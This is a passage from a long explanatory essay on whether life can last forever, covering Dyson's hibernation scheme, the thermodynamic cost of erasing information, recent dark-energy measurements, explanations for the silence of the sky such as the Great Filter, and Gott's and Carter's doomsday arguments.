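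Pierre Noyes and James Lindesay, in *Scientific Eschatology*, add that a constant horizon also limits memory. The information a region can hold depends on the area of its boundary, and their formula gives about 10¹²² bits for our horizon. This rules out an archive that grows for ever, including one based on the angles between stars. A region with finitely many possible states must also eventually return to any state it has been in before, and they call such returns "maximally destructive of information".

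They do suggest one hope, which is to run an engine forever on the horizon's warmth. Krauss and Starkman had already considered and rejected this idea, and the second law of thermodynamics supports their objection. An engine needs something colder than its heat source, and in this universe cooling anything below the horizon's temperature would take more energy than the engine could give back.

### Why they doubted endless life in any universe

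Krauss and Starkman also argued that life must end even if the cosmological constant is zero. They found that a civilisation could not avoid rationing by collecting energy for ever. A machine can gather matter from far away only by gravity, which is too weak to overcome the expansion of the universe beyond a certain distance. If the universe were flat and contained nothing but matter, ever larger structures might keep forming, but the largest would collapse into black holes. Radiation thins out too quickly for a collector to gather an infinite amount, unless the collector started with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

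This does not undermine Dyson's scheme, because he had already assumed a finite store. Not everyone accepts it, however. Vaas reports that John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik later argued that very slight unevenness in the expansion would create temperature differences, which a machine could use to process information indefinitely.

Their objection to hibernation is more serious. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and, by Dyson's own reasoning, cannot run below a certain temperature. The clock will also break eventually, and nobody can repair it while everybody is asleep. Engineers could build many clocks, but with finite material they can only reduce the chance of failure in each period of sleep, and there is no last period. The scheme would work only if that chance fell fast enough from one sleep to the next to keep the total over all time small, and Dyson did not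 show that it could.

Krauss and Starkman also doubted that the radiators would keep working. Dyson's formula for heat loss fails once the wavelength of the heat is much larger than the radiator. By the last row of the table, that wavelength is 10 kilometres and rising, so a society would have to keep spreading the same matter over a growing space.

### The heat cost of erasing information

Life might do better than Dyson's hypothesis allows if it could think without producing heat. Physicists once believed that every step of a computation had to produce some, but Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the unavoidable cost comes from erasing information. Before an erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The number of possible states has halved, so the surroundings must take up the lost entropy as heat. The least possible amount is

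heat = k × T × ln 2

for each bit, where ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012 by measuring the heat from a microscopic bead that stored one bit in a laser trap. Steps that can run backwards have no minimum cost, provided that they are slow enough and the computer stays in thermal contact with its surroundings.

Krauss and Starkman replied that a mind cannot avoid erasing data. A civilisation with finite matter has a finite memory, so it must clear space whenever it observes something or starts a new calculation. It could avoid this by rearranging the same data for ever, but they did not think that should be called life. They also showed that a civilisation can only ever receive a finite number of photons from the background radiation, so it eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings.

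Erasing information takes less energy as the temperature falls, which is why some researchers have suggested that old civilisations are silent because they are waiting for a colder universe. Because of this, an endless series of erasures could use a finite total amount of energy, so the energy needed for erasure does not by itself refute Dyson. Krauss and Starkman relied on a more general argument. They reasoned that a system drops to a lower energy state each time it loses heat, and a finite system has only a limited number of lower states, so it cannot keep losing heat forever.

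In 1999 Jaume Garriga, Viatcheslav Mukhanov and colleagues accepted that no civilisation could last forever and considered whether one could at least leave a message (*Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*). In their cosmology, a universe with a cosmological constant occasionally produces a bubble that grows into a new universe with galaxies of its own. A civilisation could put its records in a strong container and hope that a bubble engulfed it. But black holes also appear at random, and they outnumber the bubbles by a factor of about e to the power 10¹²². A civilisation might be able to create a new universe by crushing a small region of space, but it would still need far more attempts than there are particles in the visible universe. The remaining hope was that unknown physics inside black holes might make them passages to new universes.

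### If dark energy weakens

The argument from a lowest temperature works only if dark energy is exactly constant. Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is −1, dark energy is a cosmological constant and its density stays the same as space expands, but if w is above −1, its density falls.

In 2002 the physicists Katherine Freese and William Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, repeated Dyson's calculation for these other cases. If w has any fixed value above −1, the expansion can still accelerate for ever, but the temperature of the horizon falls as 1/t. A hibernating society cools more slowly than that, so the horizon's temperature never limits it and Dyson's result holds again. They also studied dark energy that comes from a slowly changing field. If the field's energy varies as its strength to the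 power n, life can continue when n is below −2, but not when n is between −2 and 0, because the universe then cools too slowly.

Freese and Kinney also answered the argument about energy states. The size of the horizon sets the lowest energy that a system can have. If the horizon keeps growing, lower energy states keep becoming available, and a system can go on losing heat without ever reaching a lowest state. They called this speculative and admitted that such a system might not count as finite. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a fixed amount of matter can keep spreading out for ever and still work as a mind, and no one has designed a mind that could.

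They conceded that memory is finite as long as the expansion accelerates, because new material is out of reach. They thought life might continue forever even though every individual must die.

| Dark energy | Future of the universe | Prospects for life |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (w = −1) | Expands exponentially, with a lowest temperature | Finite, though it could be extremely long |
| Thins out (w stays above −1) | Expands and keeps cooling | Endless by Freese and Kinney's calculation; finite by Krauss and Starkman's |
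| Fades, then turns attractive | Stops expanding and collapses | Finite by Dyson's calculation; endless in Tipler's theory, if life could steer the collapse |
| Grows denser (w stays below −1) | Tears apart galaxies, then atoms | Finite, with no known escape |

Vaas doubts that Tipler's theory would still work in a collapsing universe. If dark energy is a uniform property of space, intelligent beings could not gather it in one place as they can gather matter, so they could not use it to steer the collapse.

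### What the latest measurements show

The best evidence about w comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps galaxies to trace how fast space has expanded. Researchers usually fit two numbers to the data, the present value of w and how much it has been changing. The hints of March 2025 came from combining DESI's map with other observations, as *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) describes. Combined with the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, DESI's data differed from a constant by 3.1 sigma. Adding observations of exploding stars (supernovae) gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue.

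The evidence since then has been mixed. Recalibrating the supernovae behind the highest figure lowered it from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* adds measurements of how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light, and finds 3.0 sigma, which it calls a "weak preference" for change. Leaving out the supernovae still gives 2.6 sigma, so an error in their calibration cannot fully explain the result. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds 2.8 sigma when DESI's data are combined with the microwave background, but no significant sign of change in DESI's data alone. Robert Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a new catalogue of nearly 3,000 supernovae also favours change.

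Cosmologists remain divided. Govert Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result. George Efstathiou, who had already doubted the evidence in 2025, says the team puts the chance of a fluke at only 1 in 50,000, but he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. Odds of 1 in 50,000 roughly match the old figure of 4.2 sigma, while 3.2 sigma corresponds to about 1 in 700. Neither figure allows for mistakes in the measurements. Berkeley Lab (2026) announced in April that DESI had finished its planned five-year map of more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and expects the first dark energy results from all five years in 2027.

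These measurements reopen a question about the fate of life that many physicists had treated as closed since 1998, but they don't yet favour Dyson. They suggest that dark energy is weakening now, while his scheme depends on what it does over all future time. If dark energy fades away completely, the universe will return to the slowing expansion that he assumed. If it fades only to a smaller constant value, there will again be a horizon and a lowest temperature, and Krauss and Starkman's argument will apply. It could also become attractive and make the universe collapse. The formula that researchers fit to the data can't be used to tell which of these will happen. With the values from the study that found 3.0 sigma, the formula predicts that the acceleration will end before the universe has doubled in size, but researchers chose the formula to describe the past.

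Measurements that matched a constant dark energy perfectly would not prove that life must end, because Freese and Kinney's result holds even for a fixed w only slightly above −1. Every measurement has some margin of error, so telescopes could never show that dark energy is exactly constant, although they could show that it is changing.

### Assumptions about matter and about minds

Many assumptions in this debate are about ordinary physics, and some have already changed. They include how space expands, how much heat matter can radiate and whether matter lasts. If protons decay after about 10³⁷ years, for example, Dyson's society would have done only about 3 × 10¹⁷ years of thinking by then. To continue, it would have to rebuild itself out of electrons and other light particles, at densities so low that nobody knows whether any structure could hold together.

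The scaling hypothesis makes claims about both physics and experience. Quantum mechanics implies that the slowed copy would go through the same states in the same order, but not that the copy would feel anything, or that a thought spread over a million years would feel like one that takes a second. Krauss and Starkman accepted the hypothesis for the sake of argument, and Freese and Kinney built on it, so their disagreement does not test it.

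Hibernation also assumes that a mind can stop completely and resume as the same mind. Some evidence for this comes from heart operations in which surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops. Many of these patients wake with their memories and personality intact. Those pauses last less than an hour, however, and the brain's structure survives them. On Dyson's schedule, a mind would eventually sleep a million years for every year awake, and its structure would have to survive each sleep.

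These physicists also disagree about what it means to live for ever. Dyson counted moments of experience, but a mind with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so an infinite number of moments must include repetitions. Krauss and Starkman would not call endless repetition life. Freese and Kinney were willing to call life immortal even if no individual was. Dyson wanted memory to grow without limit as well as infinite time, and by that standard a constant horizon would prevent the society he imagined from living for ever, even if it never ran out of energy.

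## Forecasts from the silence of the sky

If intelligent life can last for billions of years, some of it may already have done so. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, more than twice the age of the Earth, so other civilisations could have begun long before ours. What became of them would be evidence about what may become of us. Scientists have reasoned this way for a century, first from a strange light in the sky and later from the lack of any sign of other civilisations.

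Haldane gave an early example at the start of *Daedalus*. He and two other guests at a dance in India were watching a great new star in the Milky Way. The popular theory was that two stars had collided, or a star and a nebula. Haldane suggested that it might be "the last judgment of some inhabited world", or an experiment in radioactivity that had worked too well, and that these might be the same thing. He meant this as part of the case against science, since people who learned to do such experiments might destroy themselves in the same way. Astronomers now explain these stars, called novae, as explosions on white dwarfs, the dense cores left by dead stars. A white dwarf draws hydrogen from a companion star until the hydrogen explodes.

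### Looking for waste heat

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson started from a forecast of industrial growth and worked out what astronomers should look for. Industry develops much faster than stars do, so any civilisation we observe has probably had technology for millions of years. At 1 per cent a year, population and industry grow a trillionfold in less than 3,000 years. A few centuries later, a civilisation like ours would need all the light of its star.

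Dyson thought it could collect that light by taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter. This would use as much energy as the sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the sun, the material would form a shell two or three metres thick, which is thick enough to live in and to hold the machinery. The shell would have to give off as much energy as it absorbed. At 200 to 300 kelvin it would do so as infrared radiation with a wavelength of about 10 microns, which passes through our atmosphere. Astronomers could therefore find such a civilisation even if it had no interest in sending messages.

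Dyson suggested that others might have built these "Dyson spheres", but he did not predict that people would. In a 1966 passage quoted in Ćirković's *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, he dismissed thinking about a grand human future as idle dreams or science fiction. Asking what astronomers might observe allowed him to "transpose the dreams of a frustrated engineer into a framework of respectable astronomy". But he could extrapolate only from human industrial growth, so the astronomy still depended on a forecast about people.

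In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev made the same assumption about growth when he sorted civilisations by the power they use. He wanted to know how strong a radio signal each kind could send.

| Type | Power source | Watts | Years to reach it from 1964, at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | About what humanity used in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 0 |
| II | The whole output of a star | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 |
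| III | The output of a galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5,800 |

Later writers spaced the types evenly, each using ten billion times as much power as the one before, and allowed decimal values. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts humanity at 0.73 on this version of the scale in 2025.

The dates come only from compounding an assumed growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) note in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that energy use has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year since 1964, and that AI's demand for electricity has lately grown by 15 per cent. Starting from today's energy use, humanity would need the sun's whole output in about 3,100 years at 1 per cent annual growth, 1,400 at 2.1 per cent and 200 at 15 per cent. In their model such growth must stop, because even at 1 per cent a year a civilisation would have to expand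 faster than light once its frontier was 300 light years from home. A civilisation could not reach Type III in Kardashev's 5,800 years, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Growth may also stop long before it reaches a physical limit. Corbet (2025) points out in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979.

### Hart and Tipler's argument from absence

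In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in the galaxy, they would already be here. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he estimated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million if each colony paused before building more ships. The tension between the galaxy's age and size and the absence of visitors is usually called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. National Central University's *「尋找外星生命」課程研讀材料*, a set of course readings from Taiwan, reproduces the four kinds of explanation that Hart set out to reject: travel between stars is not feasible, nobody has chosen to come, nobody has had time, or they came once and we do not see them now.

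The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist" (1980). Ornstein's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) describes him as replacing Hart's human-like colonists with machines, which are tougher and cheaper to support. Each probe would build copies of itself from material at its destination and send them on to other stars. The builders would pay for only a few probes, and the rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species" (Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, 2026). Tipler estimated that with rockets like ours the probes could explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years. His argument was also partly a forecast about machine intelligence, because he assumed that any species able to communicate between stars would eventually build a self-copying machine about as intelligent as a human.

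The argument does not depend much on how fast the probes travel. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If the probes travelled ten light years at a time and spent 5,000 years at each stop making copies, each hop would take 1,000 years. The 10,000 hops and stops needed to cross the galaxy would then take 60 million years, still less than one per cent of its age.

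In 1981 the astronomers William Newman and Carl Sagan replied to Hart by modelling colonies that grow slowly and send out settlers only as they fill up. Under these assumptions, exploring the galaxy takes between 50 million and a billion years, according to Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) in *The Search for Technosignatures*. This weakens Hart's figures, but a billion years is still only a tenth of the time available. In 1983 Sagan and Newman answered Tipler by arguing that probes that copy themselves without limit could spread through the galaxy like an infection, so sensible civilisations would not build them. That is a good reason for caution, but it explains the silence only if every civilisation was cautious or the cautious ones stopped the others.

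Vidal and colleagues object more simply that people have barely looked for probes, even in our own solar system. Hart and Tipler treated the absence of visitors as a fact, but we have found none partly because we have searched so little. In work described in Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, the astronomer David Kipping extends Hart and Tipler's argument to other galaxies. He reasons that probes able to cross one galaxy in a few million years could also reach others, so anyone who accepts Tipler's premises has to explain why nobody has come from those galaxies either.

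### The Great Filter

In his 1998 essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson asked what the silence means for us. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. They include a suitable planet, the first molecules that copy themselves, simple and then complex cells, many-celled animals, tool use, our present stage, and expansion. Since nobody seems to have completed the last step, at least one step must be very hard. He called the combined difficulty of the steps the Great Filter.

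A small calculation shows why its position matters. Suppose the galaxy has a million planets like the Earth. Let p be the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation later spreads visibly. The expected number of spreading civilisations is a million times p times q. A silent galaxy suggests that this number is no more than about one, but it does not show which of p and q is small. If p is one in a million, q can be close to 1, so the hard steps are behind us and our prospects may be good. If p is one in ten, q can be no more than about one in 100,000, and almost every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to spread visibly.

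For this reason Hanson thought that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news. If biologists found microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be the rare step. We would then raise our estimate of p and lower our estimate of q. Fossils of complex animals would be worse, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the rare one. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. But a low q does not have to mean extinction, because a civilisation could also live comfortably around one star for a billion years and never spread.

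In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) try to use our failure to detect other civilisations to limit how long civilisations last. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for five billion years and each producing one technological civilisation in that time. If civilisations lasted more than 5,000 years on average, we should expect at least one in the galaxy at any given time. Since we exist and have found nobody else, they take 5,000 years as an upper limit on the average lifespan.

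The limit depends almost entirely on the optimistic assumption about life. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the same calculation allows civilisations to last five million years on average. The paper concedes that civilisations lasting up to about 100,000 years could overlap and still miss one another, because signals and ships take so long to cross the galaxy. It calls its result a constraint, not a prediction, and the result gives little reason to expect our civilisation to end within 5,000 years.

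### If civilisations turn into machines

The historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that we may live in a postbiological universe, where most intelligence has moved from living tissue to machines, or was built as a machine. He reasoned that if civilisations last for thousands or millions of years after inventing computers, and improve intelligence whenever they can, they think only with brains for a short time. His argument is more about what other civilisations are like than why we don't see them. Ćirković concludes that such societies would care about efficient computing, and that astronomers should look for their engineering instead of waiting for radio messages. He and Robert Bradbury have also suggested that these societies would move to the outskirts of the galaxy, where computers can work more efficiently because it is colder.

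The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI might be the Great Filter. AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so a civilisation may face the dangers of superintelligence while still living on a single planet, where one disaster could destroy it. He suggested that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

The destruction of civilisations by AI is a difficult explanation for the silence, because the machines should be visible even if their makers are dead. An AI able to destroy a civilisation and then run its industry could also build rockets and collect starlight, and from a distance its expansion would look much like anyone else's. AI can explain the silence only if it usually perishes too, causes a collapse before it can survive without its makers, or has no reason to spread. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, acknowledges that a civilisation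 of machines might escape control and go on expanding. The silence is therefore some evidence that such expansion has seldom happened nearby, but the reason may be that few civilisations ever built AI. In that case, we can infer almost nothing from the silence about how dangerous AI would be for us.

In the same paper Garrett offers a less gloomy explanation, that civilisations survive but soon become undetectable. He assumes we can recognise a technology from when it is strong enough to notice until it is a million times more advanced. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so the detection window lasts about 20 doubling times. The window is 2,000 years if technology doubles every 100 years, 100 years if it doubles every five, and 20 years if it doubles every year. Using optimistic guesses about how often civilisations arise, he estimates that the number we could detect at any moment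 is the window's length in years divided by 100. A 20-year window gives 0.2 civilisations, so it would not be surprising to find none.

This explanation works best for radio. Within 50 years, Earth's transmissions have changed from a few powerful broadcasts to billions of weak, scattered signals. It works less well for Dyson's waste heat, because a better technology that used more energy would make a civilisation easier to see. Garrett accepts this and recommends searching for large structures that could last for millions of years. He also admits that an advanced AI might build stronger radio beacons than ours instead of giving up radio. His explanation therefore requires old civilisations to be advanced and to use only modest amounts of energy.

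They may instead be waiting for a colder universe, in which erasing information will take less energy. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculated that a civilisation which saved its resources until the far future could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with them. If civilisations want that extra computing, the oldest may have explored the galaxy long ago and then become dormant.

Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. A computer has to put the disorder from its erased bits somewhere, and the waiting hypothesis assumes that only the background of the sky can take it. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its greatest possible disorder and can absorb one bit of disorder for every bit erased, whatever the temperature of the sky. A civilisation can use that matter as well now as later. Waiting also wastes fuel,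 because the stars keep burning what a waiting civilisation could have saved. One might expect a civilisation trying to save fuel to put out the stars, but none seems to be doing so.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that expansion by machines would take few resources but be hard to see. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day, not counting the energy needed to slow it down. A civilisation that launched one a year for 10,000 years could reach every star within about 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be up to a billion within a few million years. The astronomer Sergey Popov had argued that rational AI would see no point in expansion driven by prestige. Ivliev answers that even a rational civilisation would want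 backups against disaster, and that at least some civilisations would send them.

From this he concludes that no civilisation within reach of us has ever had a self-maintaining, AI-run industry in space. He puts that stage 50 to 200 years ahead of humanity, which would place the filter uncomfortably close. But the two halves of the argument conflict, because the smaller and quieter the probes are, the less significant it is that we haven't found any. Until people have searched the Moon and the asteroids carefully, a model in which quiet probes are everywhere fits the evidence about as well as one in which there are none.

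### Explanations that need no filter ahead

In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that there may be no paradox to explain. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying probabilities, such as the chance that life begins and the chance that it becomes intelligent. They tend to use a single best guess for each, which hides how uncertain the guesses are.

Sandberg and his colleagues illustrate this with nine unknown chances, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. Each averages 0.1, and multiplying the nine averages gives one civilisation for every billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding it empty seems negligible. But if several of the chances happen to be very small, the product is tiny. When the researchers allowed for the whole range of values, about one galaxy in five came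 out empty, although the average was still 100 civilisations. Using the real state of knowledge about the origin of life, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. A silent sky is then roughly what we should have expected, and it gives no special reason to fear the future. It doesn't give much reassurance either, because a lack of civilisations in the past doesn't show whether ours will survive.

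Hanson, Daniel Martin and two colleagues assumed in 2021 that some civilisations expand very fast and visibly change the regions they occupy. Light from a region a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us. An expansion starting there at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years after its light, giving us plenty of time to notice it. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 110 million years after its light, so we are less likely to see a faster civilisation before it reaches us. Using a model based on this reasoning and on how early humanity appeared in cosmic history, they estimated that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

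That forecast leaves room for humanity to expand until it meets its neighbours, but our chances of expanding may be low. Suppose that civilisations that expand begin as quiet ones like ours. If even one other quiet civilisation has existed in our galaxy, then fewer than about one in 10,000 of them can go on to expand. A higher chance of expansion would mean fewer quiet civilisations in the galaxy. Ivliev objects that the model assumes expansion is easy to see, so its conclusions would be weaker if expansion were hard to see.

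Corbet favours a more mundane picture, in which the galaxy has perhaps 100,000 civilisations whose technology has levelled off somewhat above ours. None can build a Dyson sphere, or none sees any reason to. They may send out slow probes, but they lose interest after meeting about 100 other civilisations, and they still fear that their probes will go wrong. Probes travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach that many civilisations in less than two million years, within about 1,800 light years of home.

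The idea's weak point, as Corbet admits, is that it requires every civilisation to stop. The numbers are also a problem, because if one explorer has to cover a thousandth of the galaxy to meet 100 civilisations, about a thousand such explorers would cover all of it, and the Sun would lie in one of their regions. The idea fits the silence better if civilisations usually find one another by radio and never send probes, or if their probes ignored the Earth. It can at least be tested. Corbet reports that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect signals like Earth's from 650 light years away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, about ten would be within that distance.

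### What the searches have ruled out

These explanations lead to different forecasts for us, and different discoveries would count against them.

| Why the sky is silent | What to expect for humanity | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence very rarely begins | No special danger ahead | Life of independent origin nearby |
| AI ends civilisations early | Great danger within a few centuries | Many old civilisations, living or mechanical |
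| Civilisations soon become undetectable | Survival, with technology we would not recognise | Old civilisations that still use radio or capture starlight |
| Civilisations are waiting for the cold | A very long future, mostly spent asleep | Proof that waiting gains nothing |
| Few develop AI-run industry in space | A dangerous threshold in 50 to 200 years | Old probes in the solar system |
| Fast expanders have not reached us yet | Room to expand, then neighbours | Many quiet civilisations in our galaxy |
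| Technology levels off | A modest future, perhaps with radio contact | A Dyson sphere, a powerful beacon or an old probe |

Searches have been most effective at ruling out civilisations that use very large amounts of energy. The G-HAT survey looked for waste heat in about 100,000 galaxies and found no obvious case of a civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. A civilisation using a tenth of the starlight could have escaped notice. Richard Carrigan's 2009 search of our own galaxy used a catalogue of 250,000 infrared sources covering 96 per cent of the sky, as Centauri Dreams recounts. It could have detected a complete Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, but a circle of that radius covers only about 0.03 per cent of the galaxy's disc.

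More recent surveys have found candidates but no confirmed sphere. Corbet lists two searches that reported seven and 54 candidates, and notes that another astronomer has questioned them. Radio astronomers have picked up several puzzling signals, including the "Wow!" signal of 1977, but none has been found again in the same place.

The search for visitors has hardly begun. Vidal and colleagues cite a study which concluded that even an industrial civilisation on Earth would be unlikely to leave recognisable objects or fossils after four million years. That is less than a thousandth of the planet's history, so a probe could have landed at almost any time without leaving anything to find. The Moon has no weather and would preserve a probe for much longer, but very few people have looked for one there.

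Even a perfect search that found nothing would not show whether the filter is behind us or ahead. Someone who thinks the hard steps are equally likely to be behind us or ahead should expect a silent sky either way, so the silence gives no reason to change those odds. It is evidence only against the view that civilisations are common and usually spread in ways we could see. A discovery would change the odds much more. If the new radio telescope detected ten ordinary civilisations within 650 light years, Corbet's description of the galaxy would look about right, and by Hanson's reasoning our chances of ever spreading beyond the solar system would look far worse.

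## Forecasts from our place in time

Two further arguments estimate how long humanity will last from even less evidence than the silence of the sky, and neither examines any particular danger. One, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, uses humanity's age. The other uses the number of people who have lived so far. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it about ten years before Gott's paper but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989.

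### Gott's rule

In 1969 Gott saw the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think his visit came at a special moment, so he treated it as a random point in the Wall's life. On that assumption, there was a 95 per cent chance that the visit fell in the middle 95 per cent of that life, outside the first fortieth and the last. If it came just after the first fortieth, the Wall's future would be 39 times as long as its past. If it came just before the last fortieth, the future would be only 1/39 as long. So, with 95 per cent confidence,

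past ÷ 39 < future < 39 × past

For the Berlin Wall, this gave a range of 11 weeks to 312 more years, and the Wall fell 20 years later. The same reasoning gives anything a 50% chance of lasting at least as long in the future as it has already lasted.

Gott applied the rule to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule predicts that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott notes in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that mammal species last two million years on average. Based on that average alone, one would expect a mammal species to last between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years.

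He also tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. For the 313 heads of state and government then in power, the rule was right 295 times and wrong 17 times, with one case undecided.

### Why the successes prove little

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that results like these are almost guaranteed. If someone collects things without regard to their age, about 95 per cent of them will be in the middle 95 per cent of their lives. This does not mean that a particular thing of known age has an even chance of doubling that age.

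In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died. Gott objected that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his rule works for the whole sample or for a random dog. But an owner who knows that a dog is twelve, and how long dogs live, can predict its lifespan much better than the rule can. Gott's best defence is that we have no records of how long other intelligent species last.

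Caves accepts the rule for things with no typical lifespan, where anything that has reached a given age has an even chance of reaching twice that age. The rule fails for people, giving a month-old baby a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a day and a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, found that among Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the longer runs roughly followed the pattern the rule requires, but the short ones did not. The rule gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but the real figure was about 78 per cent.

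Olum doubts that humanity fits the pattern either. Our survival for 200,000 years is evidence that natural disasters rarely destroy a species like ours, but it is a poor guide to dangers from technology that is only decades old. He thinks we may well either destroy ourselves fairly soon or settle the galaxy and last a very long time, and that anything in between is less likely.

The result also depends on whether we count years or births. If we think of ourselves as random people rather than visitors at a random date, we should count births, because far more people have lived in recent centuries than in early ones. About 100 billion births so far would mean between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion still to come. At today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, those births would take between 20 years and 30,000 years, an upper limit 260 times smaller than the one we get by counting years.

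### The argument from birth rank

Carter and Leslie also counted births, but their argument starts from ordinary estimates of the dangers and adjusts them using birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the small urn is now 100,000 times as likely as the large one to be the urn chosen.

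Now suppose that either 200 billion people will ever live or 200 trillion will, and that your birth rank is about 100 billion. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion in the short history and one in 200 trillion in the long one. Bayes's rule says to multiply the prior odds, those you gave before considering your rank, by the ratio of these chances:

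new odds = prior odds × (1/200 billion) ÷ (1/200 trillion) = prior odds × 1,000

Equal priors therefore become odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. This result depends heavily on the prior, but not on the exact rank, as long as the rank is below 200 billion.

| Chance of the smaller total before considering birth rank | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
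| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

At today's birth rate, humanity would reach a total of 200 billion births in about 770 years and 200 trillion in about 1.5 million years. Nobody thinks these are the only possible totals, and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calls the choice between two totals an oversimplification of what Carter described. In general, each doubling of the total halves the chance of having any particular birth rank. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) traces this to the way Bayesian reasoning ordinarily penalises any hypothesis that allows many possible outcomes. The resulting shift in probability towards smaller totals does not depend on the middle of history being special.

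### Treating a birth rank as a random draw

People often object that we know too much about ourselves to count as random. Bostrom replies in the book's next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, that a ball drawn at random is still a random ball however closely we examine it afterward. Further facts about ourselves matter only if they bear on how many people will live, and those that do, such as evidence about nuclear weapons, belong in the prior. Bostrom concedes that the argument would have misled a Stone Age thinker, but if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, nine-tenths of them will be right.

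A deeper objection is that our place in history was not drawn at random. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that without a physical process that assigns people to places in history, we may treat our place as random but are not rationally required to. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, answer that equal probabilities can simply express ignorance. A game-show contestant can give each of three doors a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it at random.

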